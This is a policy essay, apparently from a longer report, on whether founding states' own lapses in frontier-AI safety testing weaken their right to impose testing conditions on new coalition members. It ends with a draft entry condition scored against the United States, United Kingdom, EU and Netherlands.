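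The two cases differ in what a country loses by complying when a founder does not. A small state that drops its ownership rules risks the grey list whatever Washington does, so it has a strong reason to keep them. A bank regulator that complies alone may put its banks at a disadvantage, and it does not risk a grey listing if it waits. AI testing is closer to banking. If a government makes its developer wait five weeks for tests while American rivals launch at once, the developer will make the same complaint that European banks made to their regulators.

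## Whether a founder's double standard defeats an entry condition

If a developer complains about waiting for tests, its government may argue to the coalition that states that have weakened their own testing have no right to require it of new members. That argument combines at least four objections, and the same conduct by a founder may support one but not another.

| Case | What founders did | Measure affected | Could a relevant difference justify it? |
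|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Kept its testing framework secret, paused public reports and asked developers to keep new models from British testers | Publication, and Britain's access | Partly: secrecy protects test questions, but hardly thresholds or time limits |
| United Kingdom | Renamed its institute, dropped bias from its work and passed no testing law | Name and remit; legal force never rose | Partly: most developers are abroad, but most applicants could say the same |
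| Paris summit and the Network | Left testing out of a statement and "safety" out of a name | Name | None needed: there was no testing rule to break |
| 2026 declarations | Canada, Australia and Singapore called for mandatory tests that they are not known to require | Legal force | Yes, if the duty starts on the same day for everyone |
| EU enlargement | Asked candidates to protect minorities under a convention that five members had not ratified | Legal force of a comparable rule | Weakly: France cited its constitution |
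| Financial standards | The United States exempted its own companies from ownership reports, and the EU kept exceptions to bank rules | Legal force of a comparable rule | Partly: a good American record elsewhere, and many small European banks |

A difference is relevant only if the founder would accept the same excuse from an applicant in the same position. France's excuse probably fails this test, and so does Britain's if Britain demands a testing law from an applicant whose models, like its own, come from abroad.

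The American case is harder to classify because the United States doesn't ask other states to test. But in September 2026 it treated early access to new models as vital to its own security while asking companies to deny Britain that access, partly because the companies were American. The United States would probably not accept the same reason if Britain asked London-based Google DeepMind to keep a new model from American testers.

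The clearest double standards in the table come from outside AI because no AI coalition is yet known to require new members to have a safety-testing law.

### A bad example does not make testing unnecessary

The founders' cuts to their own testing don't show that testing is unnecessary, though an applicant might argue that they do. A model that can find unknown flaws in hospital software is dangerous whether or not the American government has examined it. Lieblich (2024), in *Whataboutism in International Law*, gives the example of a doctor who smokes and urges a patient to quit. The patient may resent the advice, but smoking is still harmful.

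A founder's conduct can still be evidence about the rule. If the founder's own experts had found testing useless, that would count against it, but there is little sign of that in the record. CAISI reportedly continued testing when officials paused its public reports, and AISI has kept finding flaws. The founding governments cited growth, security and national advantage as reasons for their changes, and none is known to have said that tests had failed to reveal dangers.

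A founder's conduct might also show that a rule is badly drafted. *Why does possessing standing to blame matter* similarly argues that, in quarrels between individuals, debating a critic's right to complain is worthwhile mainly because it can improve both sides' understanding of the supposed wrong. Britain's trouble with access is a reason to rewrite the part of the rule that covers access, but it doesn't weaken the case for testing.

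It is hard for an applicant to accuse a founder of hypocrisy without treating the broken rule as valuable. In *Limitations of hypocrisy as a strategy of critique in international politics*, Millar (2024) makes this point about accusations of hypocrisy in general, drawing on the political scientist Martha Finnemore. Millar adds that the accusation suits critics who want to reform a system better than those who want to replace it. An applicant that thinks testing is pointless would do better to argue that directly than to cite the founders' record.

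### Whether the founder may still complain

A more serious objection is that the rule is sound, but a founder with a double standard may not be entitled to demand that others keep it. Philosophers call this entitlement standing. In an example from Fritz and Miller's *Hypocrisy and the Standing to Blame*, Jeff and Kate both cheat on a law school admission test, and Jeff reproaches Kate for it. Kate did wrong, but she can reasonably ask who Jeff is to blame her.

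Jeff is a hypocrite only if, besides breaking the rule, he is disposed to blame others for cheating but not himself, without a good reason for the difference. If he were ashamed of cheating and blamed himself as he blames Kate, he could criticise her. So could Nina, another of Fritz and Miller's characters, who keeps lying out of weakness and feels awful every time.

Fritz and Miller argue that people have a right to blame one another because they are moral equals to whom the same rules apply. Someone who exempts himself from blame without good reason rejects that equality, at least implicitly. Since his own right to blame depends on it, he loses his standing to blame others. R. Jay Wallace similarly argued in 2010 that hypocrites treat other people's interests as less important than their own, because they shield themselves from criticism while exposing others to it.

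The philosopher Macalester Bell objected that mean or arrogant people don't lose the right to blame, and that others can learn even from a hypocrite's criticism. Fritz and Miller reply that an arrogant person need not exempt himself, and that criticism can be useful even when the critic has no right to make it. Fritz and Miller (2021) also describe a rival explanation, that hypocrites lose their standing because they don't take the rule seriously. *Why the Moral Equality Account of Hypocrisy Does Not Fail After All* (2024) defends the argument from equality against three challenges. A founder that exempted itself from testing would probably lose its standing on either account.

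For this objection to succeed, an applicant must show that the founder broke a comparable rule, blames others for breaking it, won't blame itself and has no good excuse. British ministers would be in a weak position if they condemned an applicant for having no testing law while insisting that Britain didn't need one, but in a better position if they admitted that Britain ought to have one too. A new government can also recover the standing to criticise others that its predecessor lost. Péter Magyar's government in Hungary could criticise an EU candidate's treatment of judges in a way that Viktor Orbán's could not.

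But even if the objection succeeds, it does fairly little to undermine an entry condition. Fritz and Miller write about blame between persons, so their argument applies to states only by analogy, and an entry condition is closer to an offer than to blame. A tennis club can ask new members to pay a subscription even if its treasurer hasn't paid his own. The treasurer would look hypocritical if he scolded a late payer, but members who have paid may do so.

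Coalition members that keep the testing rule may demand that applicants follow it, even when a founder that broke it can't. If Britain broke the rule and Finland kept it, Finland could still hold an applicant to it. Finland would also have its own reason to, because a dangerous model released elsewhere could be used against Finnish hospitals. Most EU members had ratified the minorities convention by 2004, and France's refusal did not take away their right to ask candidates to ratify it.

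But these members must also apply the rule to the founder. Fritz and Miller describe Olivia, who blames herself and everyone else for lying but never blames Paige, with whom she is infatuated. They conclude that Olivia loses her standing to blame others too, because she makes an exception without good reason. Finland would be in the same position if it criticised Kenya over an untested model but kept quiet about an American one. It would have a good defence if it had objected to the American model and Washington had ignored it.

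Lieblich considers when states owe one another consistency. In an ordinary dispute between two states, the accuser's record elsewhere matters little, but it matters more when the accuser exercises something like public power, for example by acting for the international community, and when it is much stronger than the accused. A coalition that claimed to protect the world from dangerous AI would fit that description, especially in its dealings with a small applicant.

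Lieblich thinks the accuser must then explain its inconsistency or say how it will correct it. The complaint doesn't automatically defeat the accusation, because the unfairness may be minor compared with the accused's conduct. He accepts that Russia's complaints about Western hypocrisy may be relevant, but thinks the inconsistency is far too slight to justify inaction over the invasion of Ukraine. Similarly, an applicant about to release a model that could help someone make a pathogen could not excuse itself by pointing to a founder's secrecy.

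### Unfair burdens

Suppose a developer in a small country expects its new model to earn €3 million a week. A five-week test delays €15 million of income, and an American rival that launches at once may take some of the customers permanently. The developer's government could accept that testing is right and that the coalition has the right to ask for it, but still object to bearing a burden that a founder avoids.

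Unequal costs do not by themselves make a rule unfair, since any testing rule will cost most in countries with many frontier developers. An applicant claiming unfairness must show that a founder in a similar position avoids the burden, and that the applicant gets no adequate benefit in return.

Proving the founder's double standard would give the applicant a good case for better terms, but it would not show that the coalition has no right to set terms. *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) distinguishes legitimacy from justice in the same way. It argues that states disagree about what is fair, so if they supported only fully just institutions, they would rarely agree on one and would lose the institutions they need to make the world fairer.

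Consent helps a coalition's case only if the applicant had a real choice. Buchanan and Keohane doubt that a weak democracy joins the World Trade Organization voluntarily in any strong sense, because staying outside would harm it so much. An AI coalition that offered little more than expertise and joint tests would be much easier to refuse, so an applicant's agreement to unequal terms would support the coalition's case more strongly.

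The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, is openly unequal. It recognises only five nuclear-weapon states, those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. All other members give up nuclear weapons and accept inspections. In return, the treaty promises them access to peaceful nuclear technology, and Article VI commits every party to pursue negotiations in good faith on nuclear disarmament. India objected to the discrimination and refused to join, but most countries accepted the bargain. Many have since complained that the five nuclear powers have not kept their side. An AI coalition might also get states to accept openly unequal terms, but its founders would then have a promise to keep, which would be difficult to enforce without a deadline.

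### When the rule seems to serve another purpose

Suspicion about the founders' motives can damage a coalition more than an unfair burden can. An applicant might believe the founders want to protect their own companies from competition, or to give their intelligence services an early look at foreign models. A founder's neglect of its own testing seems to support this suspicion, since a government worried about dangerous models would presumably test its own country's first. But the neglect may be due to budget cuts, lobbying or an election, none of which makes the rule for newcomers a pretext.

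The applicant therefore needs to show a pattern that the other purpose explains better than safety does. Examples would be exemptions based on a developer's nationality rather than its model's capabilities, or founders' demands for copies of models that their testers didn't need. A few such signs appeared in 2026, including the nationality argument for making British testers wait and the public assessment of a Chinese model during the reported pause in American reports. Each could have an innocent explanation, and together they are not enough to prove a pretext.

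Mixed motives are also normal. A large bank may support strict capital rules partly because they hurt its smaller rivals, and the rules may still prevent a crisis. The applicant has to show that the hidden purpose distorts the rule or its application, not just that a founder benefits from the rule.

Buchanan and Keohane propose three standards for judging an international institution. It must not persist in serious injustices such as violations of basic human rights. It must provide benefits that states could not otherwise obtain, and no feasible alternative should do much better. It must also have integrity, which it lacks if its performance differs egregiously from the procedures or goals it proclaims. They cite Randall Stone's research showing that the International Monetary Fund systematically relaxed its enforcement in the 1990s for countries with rich and powerful patrons.

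These standards apply to the coalition as a whole. If one founder breaks the testing rule and the others respond as their procedures require, the coalition may keep its integrity. It loses some integrity if it excuses the founder but punishes a weaker member for the same breach. Even then it might remain legitimate, because Buchanan and Keohane allow great benefits and a lack of good alternatives to make up for failing one standard.

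Outsiders often can't see how a coalition treats its members. Buchanan and Keohane therefore use openness as a substitute test, and presume an institution illegitimate if it persistently withholds the information needed to judge it. A coalition that adopted the secret American framework would face that presumption even if all its decisions were fair. The coalition would then have to show that it had no hidden purpose, instead of the applicant having to prove that it had one.

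### How much hypocrisy a powerful founder can afford

Powerful states have survived a great deal of hypocrisy, and they may even need some. In *Legitimacy, Hypocrisy, and the Social Structure of Unipolarity*, Finnemore (2008) considers a unipole, a state with no rival of similar power. A unipole has reason to build institutions and profess principles so that other states accept its power as legitimate, but it is then tempted to break them. Finnemore concludes that unrestrained hypocrisy undermines that legitimacy, while judicious hypocrisy can help the unipole combine ideals with interests.

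Millar offers the EU's tolerance of backsliding in Hungary and Poland as a possible example, because the EU seemed to be bending its principles to preserve a union based on them. She also cites the theorist Richard Price's distinction between accepting a lesser evil and giving up a principle for material gain. A founder that briefly kept a model from its allies while repairing its own networks could claim to be accepting a lesser evil.

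Exposure makes hypocrisy harder to sustain. *Hypocrisy (Is The Greatest Luxury)* (Farrell, 2013) presents Farrell and Finnemore's argument that leaks by Chelsea Manning and Edward Snowden hurt the United States mainly by documenting what it was doing. A reply in *More on US hypocrisy* pointed out that other countries had stayed loyal to the American-led order since the Cold War, even when they opposed particular American actions. Both arguments could be right if leaving that order would have harmed those countries more than staying.

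Staying out of a coalition may be getting easier. In Carnegie Council's *Amoral American Power*, Matias Spektor, a professor speaking from São Paulo, says most observers in his part of the world see power spreading among several states. In AI, the World AI Cooperation Organization is already one alternative to joining.

Farrell and Finnemore later argued, in *Hypocrisy is a Useful Tool in Foreign Affairs*, that hypocrisy stops being useful to a president such as Donald Trump, who has little interest in the ideals behind it. The American official who cited the companies' nationality was hardly pretending to follow a shared principle. That openness may clear the administration of hypocrisy, but it gives an applicant no more reason to expect fair treatment.

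### What accusations of hypocrisy do to public support

In 2024 the political scientists Chow and Levin published two survey experiments on "whataboutism", the practice of answering an accusation by pointing to the accuser's own misdeeds. In the first, run in August and September 2021, 2,452 adult American citizens read two invented stories set in 2027, in which a foreign country abused refugees or secretly funded a candidate in a French election. The American government criticised the country and threatened to punish it.

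Chow and Levin varied the country at random between Germany, Turkey and Russia, and also varied its reply. The country refused to comment, issued a denial, or made one of three accusations against the United States: a recent similar misdeed, an old similar misdeed, or the unrelated use of torture. Participants read that independent fact-checkers had confirmed the accusation. They then rated their approval of the American government's behaviour and their support for punishing the other country.

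| The country's reply | Approval of US behaviour, compared with no comment | Support for sanctions, compared with no comment |
|---|---|---|
| Cites a recent, similar misdeed | 18 points lower | 10 points lower |
| Cites an old, similar misdeed | 13 points lower | 9 points lower |
| Cites an unrelated misdeed | 7 points lower | No significant difference |

Russia's accusations lowered approval by 21 points, about as much as Germany's, which lowered it by 22. The results for Turkey were smaller and less consistent. Participants may have paid more attention to the confirmed facts about their own country than to who raised them. In a statistical analysis of possible causes, weaker belief that American criticism was sincere accounted for nearly a third of the fall in approval, while a sense that the two countries were morally equivalent accounted for only about 5 per cent.

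In the second experiment, with 3,200 American adults in January 2022, the American government replied to the accusation by dismissing it, by admitting fault and promising or describing improvements, or by defending its record. None of these replies helped in the election story. In the refugee story, admitting fault recovered 11 points of approval, and a reminder of America's wider record on refugees recovered 8. Admitting fault may therefore help a founder, but it won't always work.

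The experiments are weak evidence of how governments decide whether to join a coalition. The participants were members of the public judging their own government in an imagined dispute, with nothing at stake. An applicant's officials would be judging a foreign government, and they would have advisers, secret information and a great deal to gain or lose. Chow and Levin also measured support for criticism and punishment rather than support for the rule itself. A participant who thought the United States should keep quiet about the abuse of refugees might still have thought the abuse was wrong.

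The findings are more relevant to public opinion within a founding state. Suppose the United States wanted to penalise a member for releasing an untested model, and the member correctly replied that the US government had waived the same test for an American company a month earlier. American voters might become less willing to support the penalty. If so, the coalition would have more trouble enforcing its rule, even if every government still believed in testing.

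### When doubt is enough to keep an applicant out

An applicant can accept the coalition's right to require testing and still decline to join because it doubts the founders' promises. Suppose membership is worth 10 to the applicant if the founders deliver what they promise, such as early access to models and help with tests, and nothing if they don't. Meeting the condition costs 4 either way. Outside the coalition, the applicant can get a benefit of 2, perhaps from a supply deal with no testing duty. If p is the chance that the founders deliver, it should join when

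10p − 4 > 2,

which means when p is above 60 per cent.

| Chance that founders deliver | Expected benefit | After the cost of 4 | Best offer elsewhere | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8 | 4 | 2 | Join |
| 50% | 5 | 1 | 2 | Stay out |

The applicant at 50 per cent may agree with every word of the rule and simply not expect to get enough for keeping it.

A founder's past conduct affects the decision by changing p, and some kinds of conduct change it much more than others. Suppose that 80 of 100 possible founders are reliable and 20 are not, and that one in five reliable founders would at some point ask companies to keep models from an ally's testers, compared with four in five unreliable ones. Then 16 reliable founders and 16 unreliable ones would make such a request. An applicant that sees a founder make one should therefore lower its estimate of p from 80 to 50 per cent and stay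 out.

A new name would have a much smaller effect. Suppose half of the reliable founders and three-fifths of the unreliable ones would drop "safety" from the name of their testing institute. That would be 40 reliable founders and 12 unreliable ones, so the applicant's estimate would fall only to about 77 per cent, and it would still join. These numbers are invented, but the effects differ because a new name reveals less about later behaviour than the other act does.

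The threshold also depends on what else the applicant could get. If Washington or Beijing improved its offer from 2 to 4, the applicant would need to be more than 80 per cent sure that the founders were reliable. If testing also gave the applicant's own banks and hospitals protection worth 3 that they would not otherwise have, the original threshold would fall from 60 to 30 per cent. An applicant that values the protection from testing can therefore accept much less reliable founders than one that joins mainly for access to models.

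## Entry terms that hold founders and applicants to one test

A coalition that wants applicants to trust its founders could hold both to the same terms. Published proposals contain many of the parts, but most cover how governments should check companies. No known proposal sets out complete admission rules for states, so any clause below without a named source is illustrative, as are all the numbers.

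### What reviewers would measure

The coalition could define its membership condition by results, requiring that competent outsiders examine every frontier model before release. Those outsiders could work for anyone, so members would not need an AI safety institute. A member that renamed its institute would still meet the condition, but would no longer meet it if the outsiders lost access to the models.

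In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Just Security, 2026), the legal scholars Martin and Kelly argue that governments can constrain frontier AI in ways that outsiders can verify, report and audit. An entry condition based on results depends on this being true. It is probably true of testers' access, because a reviewer can check logs to see how long testers had a model and which safeguards were off. It is much harder to check whether they tested the model well.

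In *Standards, Incentives, and Evidence*, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage recommends standards that are detailed in some places and flexible in others, with experts updating them over time. A coalition could follow this advice by fixing the length of access and the publication deadline in its founding text and letting a technical committee choose and revise the tests.

Requiring models to be examined is a more realistic start than requiring them to be safe enough. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, which reviews American policy, finds that no law or current proposal requires a developer's safety practices to address the risks adequately. Before setting the more ambitious condition, governments would have to agree on how much risk is acceptable, and Britain has not decided that even for itself.

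The coalition would also have to decide who counts as a competent outsider. In *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) suggest that Britain's national accreditation service certify private testing firms against requirements that AISI helps to write. If a coalition recognised these certificates, a state with no institute could hire a certified firm. Hiring one would be expensive for a poor state, and a firm that depends on developers for its income has a reason to please them.

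Developers would resist if the condition delayed each launch by weeks. Some governments might also resist, particularly those that have announced an institute but cannot get models for it to test.

### Founders first

FATF and the Basel Committee already examine their own founders. An AI coalition could go further and publish its founders' grades before it admitted anyone else, using the same reviewers and questions for founders and applicants. This would largely answer the objection that founders demand what they don't do themselves. A founder could still fail, but applicants would know before they joined, and the founder could hardly criticise them without admitting its own fault.

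The choice of reviewers matters as much as the order. If the states that wrote the condition also supplied all the reviewers, they would be judging by their own standard, the flaw the Federation of American Scientists criticised in the American framework. The coalition could reserve half the places on each review team for people from states that had not yet joined.

If two teams had to review ten founders first, with each review taking three months, the first applicant would wait 15 months. Common tools could shorten the wait. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that several national institutes and independent evaluators, including some in the United States, already use Inspect, AISI's open-source software for running tests.

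The United States would be the founder most likely to refuse review, because reviewers would have to read its framework to grade it. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* describes the eight weeks officials spent developing that framework as informal, with no published criteria or defined timelines. Britain would have less to hide, though it might dislike being graded publicly on its lack of a testing law.

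### Access and publication

Guaranteed access for other members' testers would probably help applicants more than any other clause, because it addresses the problem they can't solve domestically. If a developer in one member state finished a frontier model, testers acting for the other members would have a right to examine it before release. The 2026 Call asks only companies for such access.

The home government would need an exception for real emergencies. A narrow one might let it delay the other members' testers once per model, by up to ten working days, if it named the weakness in its own networks that it had to repair. The developer would have to postpone the release by the same number of days. Otherwise, a developer that had planned 20 working days of testing could launch on time and leave foreign testers only ten. Postponing the release would preserve their 20 days and put the launch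 at least six weeks after the model was ready.

Such a clause would have covered much of the dispute over AISI in September 2026. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days until access was restored. That figure runs from press reports of the American request to press reports of its reversal, so it is a better measure of how long Washington objected than of how long AISI went without models. Even so, 17 days is about 11 working days, close to the illustrative limit, so Washington might be able to accept the length of the exception. It would find it harder to give up its other reason for going first, that the developers are American.

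The clause creates a security risk because each additional team makes it more likely that a dangerous model, or a method of bypassing its safeguards, will leak. Ten members could not sensibly each send a team, but they could form one joint team for each model and share its findings. Members would then argue about who should be on the team.

Publication is the easiest clause to add because the Paris signatories have already promised to publish non-sensitive findings. In the text published by the Government of the Netherlands, they also want the Network to help make results comparable and accessible in different regions. A coalition could turn their promise into a duty to state, for every model, which risks the testers examined, how long they had, which safeguards were off and what they found. Readers could then easily see, for example, if nobody had tested a model for help with biological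 weapons.

In a longer paper on auditing, Brundage and his many co-authors (2026) observe that outsiders cannot reliably judge whether leading developers' safety claims are accurate, and that food supply chains and company accounts receive better scrutiny. Published summaries would only partly solve this problem, since readers would still have to trust the testers. But they would answer the complaint that applicants cannot see how a founder treats its own companies. Developers would worry about bad publicity, and the American government would have to reverse its current policy.

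### Keeping members to the terms

Hungary and Poland met the EU's conditions for joining and later weakened their courts, so an entry test alone is not enough. In a 2021 case about Maltese judges, the EU's Court of Justice held that a member state cannot change its laws in a way that reduces protection of the rule of law, because it had to respect the rule of law in order to join. An AI coalition could similarly forbid members to weaken their testing.

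An absolute ban on weakening safety testing would backfire. Suppose the minimum is 20 days of testing and a member gives testers 40. If it later cut this to 25, it would break the ban while still giving testers more time than any other member, and other governments would learn to promise only the minimum. The ban should therefore only stop members from going below the common minimum or making changes that leave testers less able to find serious dangers. A member could then drop an outdated test but not stop testing for cyberattacks. Newly elected governments would resist even this narrower ban because it would limit their power to undo their predecessors' work.

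Renewing membership periodically would help with enforcement. *AI needs its own Paris Agreement*, published in Pearls and Irritations, proposes the 2015 climate agreement as a model for AI, with trust based on verification and a framework more flexible than a classic treaty. Countries in the climate agreement submit new targets every five years, and each target should go beyond the last. Five years is far too long for AI testing, so a coalition could renew membership every two years.

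The entry terms need to settle what happens when members disagree. In the EU, Hungary kept its vote because the other members could not agree to suspend it. If membership lapsed after two years unless the reviewers confirmed that the member still met the condition, disagreement would no longer protect an offender. The reviewers should make that decision, and only a large majority of members should be able to overrule them. Otherwise one government could block Kenya's renewal over an unrelated trade dispute. Small states would object to the paperwork, and large states would object to the risk of failing a review.

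Renewal cannot hold a state that wants to leave. The United States has withdrawn from the climate agreement twice, most recently in January 2026.

Members also need something to lose if they fail. In a sceptical paper for the Hoover Institution, Koonin lists three features of AI development that set hard limits on any governance: self-interest, the difficulty of verification, and the technology's beneficial uses. He concludes that some approaches would be counterproductive, but not that governance is impossible. A coalition that takes self-interest into account would state in advance which benefits a failing member forfeits.

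The coalition should not penalise a member that fails the test by cutting it off from warnings about dangerous incidents, because that would hurt the member's hospitals and could let the damage spread to other countries. The member could instead lose its vote on standards, its seat on joint testing teams and its early access to other members' models. Losing early access would matter a great deal to Britain or Japan, but much less to the United States, which already has most of the models. This penalty is therefore weakest against the founder that other members have most reason to worry about.

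### A draft condition and four states' results

The wording below is invented, and no government has proposed it:

> A member must ensure that no developer releases a frontier model in its territory until independent evaluators have had at least 20 working days' access to the model with its safeguards switched off. Within 30 days of the release, the member must publish a summary of the risks tested, the access given and the main findings, leaving out only details that would help an attacker.

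"Independent" here means independent of the developer, so a government laboratory qualifies. The period is at the upper end of what evaluators get today. It also fits within the 30 calendar days that Washington may already request, which contain 20 to 22 working days before subtracting public holidays.

The applicant in this example is the Netherlands, which signed both 2026 declarations but is not a separate member of the Network. In September 2026 its prime minister, Rob Jetten, backed a Dutch AI safety institute, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten wants EU AI talks at UN* (2026). France belongs to the Network alongside the European Commission, so a separate Dutch application would not be strange.

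| Words in the draft | United States | United Kingdom | European Union | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "must ensure" | Fails: testing is voluntary | Fails: AISI cannot compel developers | Mostly passes: evaluation is a legal duty, but its timing rests on a recital | Same as the EU |
| "independent evaluators" | Passes when the government tests | Passes when AISI tests | Fails: the law lets developers evaluate their own models | Same as the EU; its own institute is only a plan |
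| "at least 20 working days" | Fails: 30 days is a maximum | Fails: there is no minimum | Fails: the AI Act sets no minimum | Same as the EU |
| "must publish a summary" | Fails: the framework and most results are secret | Partly passes: AISI publishes some findings | Fails: developers publish some summaries, but only where necessary | Fails: no published results are known |

All four fail. The European Union and the Netherlands come closest on the first two words, which are the hardest to satisfy because they require a law. Britain has the most experienced testers of the four outside the United States, but it fails on those two words. EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) mentions plans for new cybersecurity legislation, but the government is not known to want a power to obtain models.

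Applying the condition only to newcomers would be a double standard, because the coalition would reject the Netherlands while keeping two founders that fail on "must ensure". The coalition could avoid this by setting one date, perhaps two years ahead, for the condition to start binding everyone.

The four would need different reforms by then. The American president could order officials to publish summaries, but a lasting duty to test would probably need an act of Congress. Britain would need an act of Parliament. The Netherlands might not be free to comply by itself, because the EU's AI Act generally prevents member states from adding their own restrictions on the sale of AI. The Dutch government would then depend on the EU for the necessary law, and might also depend on the United States for access.

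The words "in its territory" are a flaw in the draft. Anthropic initially offered Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, so the model was not released in Britain, and Britain would not have broken the condition over the model its testers most wanted to see. If the draft said "anywhere", Britain would be responsible for releases it has no power to stop. Only the developer's home state could reliably meet such a rule, which is one more reason to pair the condition with guaranteed access.

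A softer draft would solve all these problems, but all four would pass it today without changing anything. It might ask members to "encourage developers to give qualified evaluators appropriate access, in line with national practice". The United States would pass even with a secret framework, and Britain would have passed even during the weeks when AISI was shut out.

### Strict terms or American membership

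The coalition therefore has to choose how strict its entry terms should be. If they are strict enough to change a founder's behaviour, they may keep out the United States, where most frontier developers are based. The coalition could loosen them until the US government accepts, but they would then require little of any member.

Earlier proposals mostly assumed that the United States would take part. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) compares three groups that might develop safety standards: the countries that signed the Seoul Declaration; the United States, other Seoul signatories and China; and a globally inclusive group. All three include the United States. A coalition without it became a serious option only after Washington began restricting other countries' access.

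The main argument against starting without the United States is that the coalition would lack authority over developers, and Krasodomski wants both the United States and China included. Starting without Washington might also provoke it into withholding more models. A loose agreement could at least keep American officials involved, and members could tighten it after the next serious incident.

Some evidence suggests waiting could pay off. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) concludes that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. If that is right, Washington may eventually want verified rules out of self-interest. In a small step toward regulation, the administration's AI task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according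 to The Straits Times.

American companies might also welcome predictable terms. ARI reports that each of the three leading developers has published a blueprint for federal legislation. A fixed test of 20 working days would be a nuisance, but companies could plan for it. They could not plan for the June export controls, which kept two models offline for 18 days, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026).

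None of this establishes when Washington would join. Mutual restraint can be rational even if neither side trusts the other enough to begin. Delay also has drawbacks, because models keep improving while governments negotiate, and members of a loose coalition would have little reason to build the laws and laboratories that a stricter one would need.

One reason to start now is demand from other countries. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) finds that middle powers, meaning influential states other than the superpowers, increasingly see a need to cooperate, and argues that Britain should help. Gore-Langton's *Cabinet sets out AI plan, seeks partners beyond US and China* (2026) reports that the Dutch cabinet published a plan in November to control the country's reliance on foreign powers. These governments could begin to test, publish and review one another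 without anyone's permission. They would then have a working rule ready if Washington changed its mind, and would find it easier to defend that rule than to negotiate a new one with the largest power present.

Developers could comply directly, even if their government did not join the coalition. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the Paris Declaration although the United States did not. A company could also sign a contract with the coalition's testers and give them 20 working days to test each model.

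A developer would accept the coalition's tests if it expected to earn more in the coalition's countries than the tests and the delay would cost. Suppose they cost €40 million for each model. If the developer expected to earn €500 million from a model in those countries, it would almost certainly accept. If it expected €30 million, it would skip those countries, and their citizens would get neither the tests nor the model.

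A second limit on direct compliance is that the home government can object. OpenAI and Anthropic were apparently legally free to refuse the White House's September 2026 request, though Stan reported at the time that Anthropic appeared to have gone along with it. A contract with foreign testers might give a developer a reason to resist such a request, but it would be useless against an order like the export controls.

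If a developer's own government ordered it not to share a model, the coalition could choose not to treat the developer as in breach. It would still keep the model off its members' markets until the testers had finished. The developer would then lose sales because of the order and would have a strong motive to lobby against the order. Members would also have to go without the newest models in the meantime.

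Whether that pressure would work depends on who is in the coalition. Britain, Canada, Norway and Japan could produce useful tests and a credible review, but the largest developers might decide to do without their business for a few months. Adding the European Union would give the group a market that few developers could ignore and a regulator that can already order a model's withdrawal. A strict coalition looks worth starting without the United States if the EU joins. If the EU stays out, the members would do better to test together under looser terms and keep the strict draft ready.
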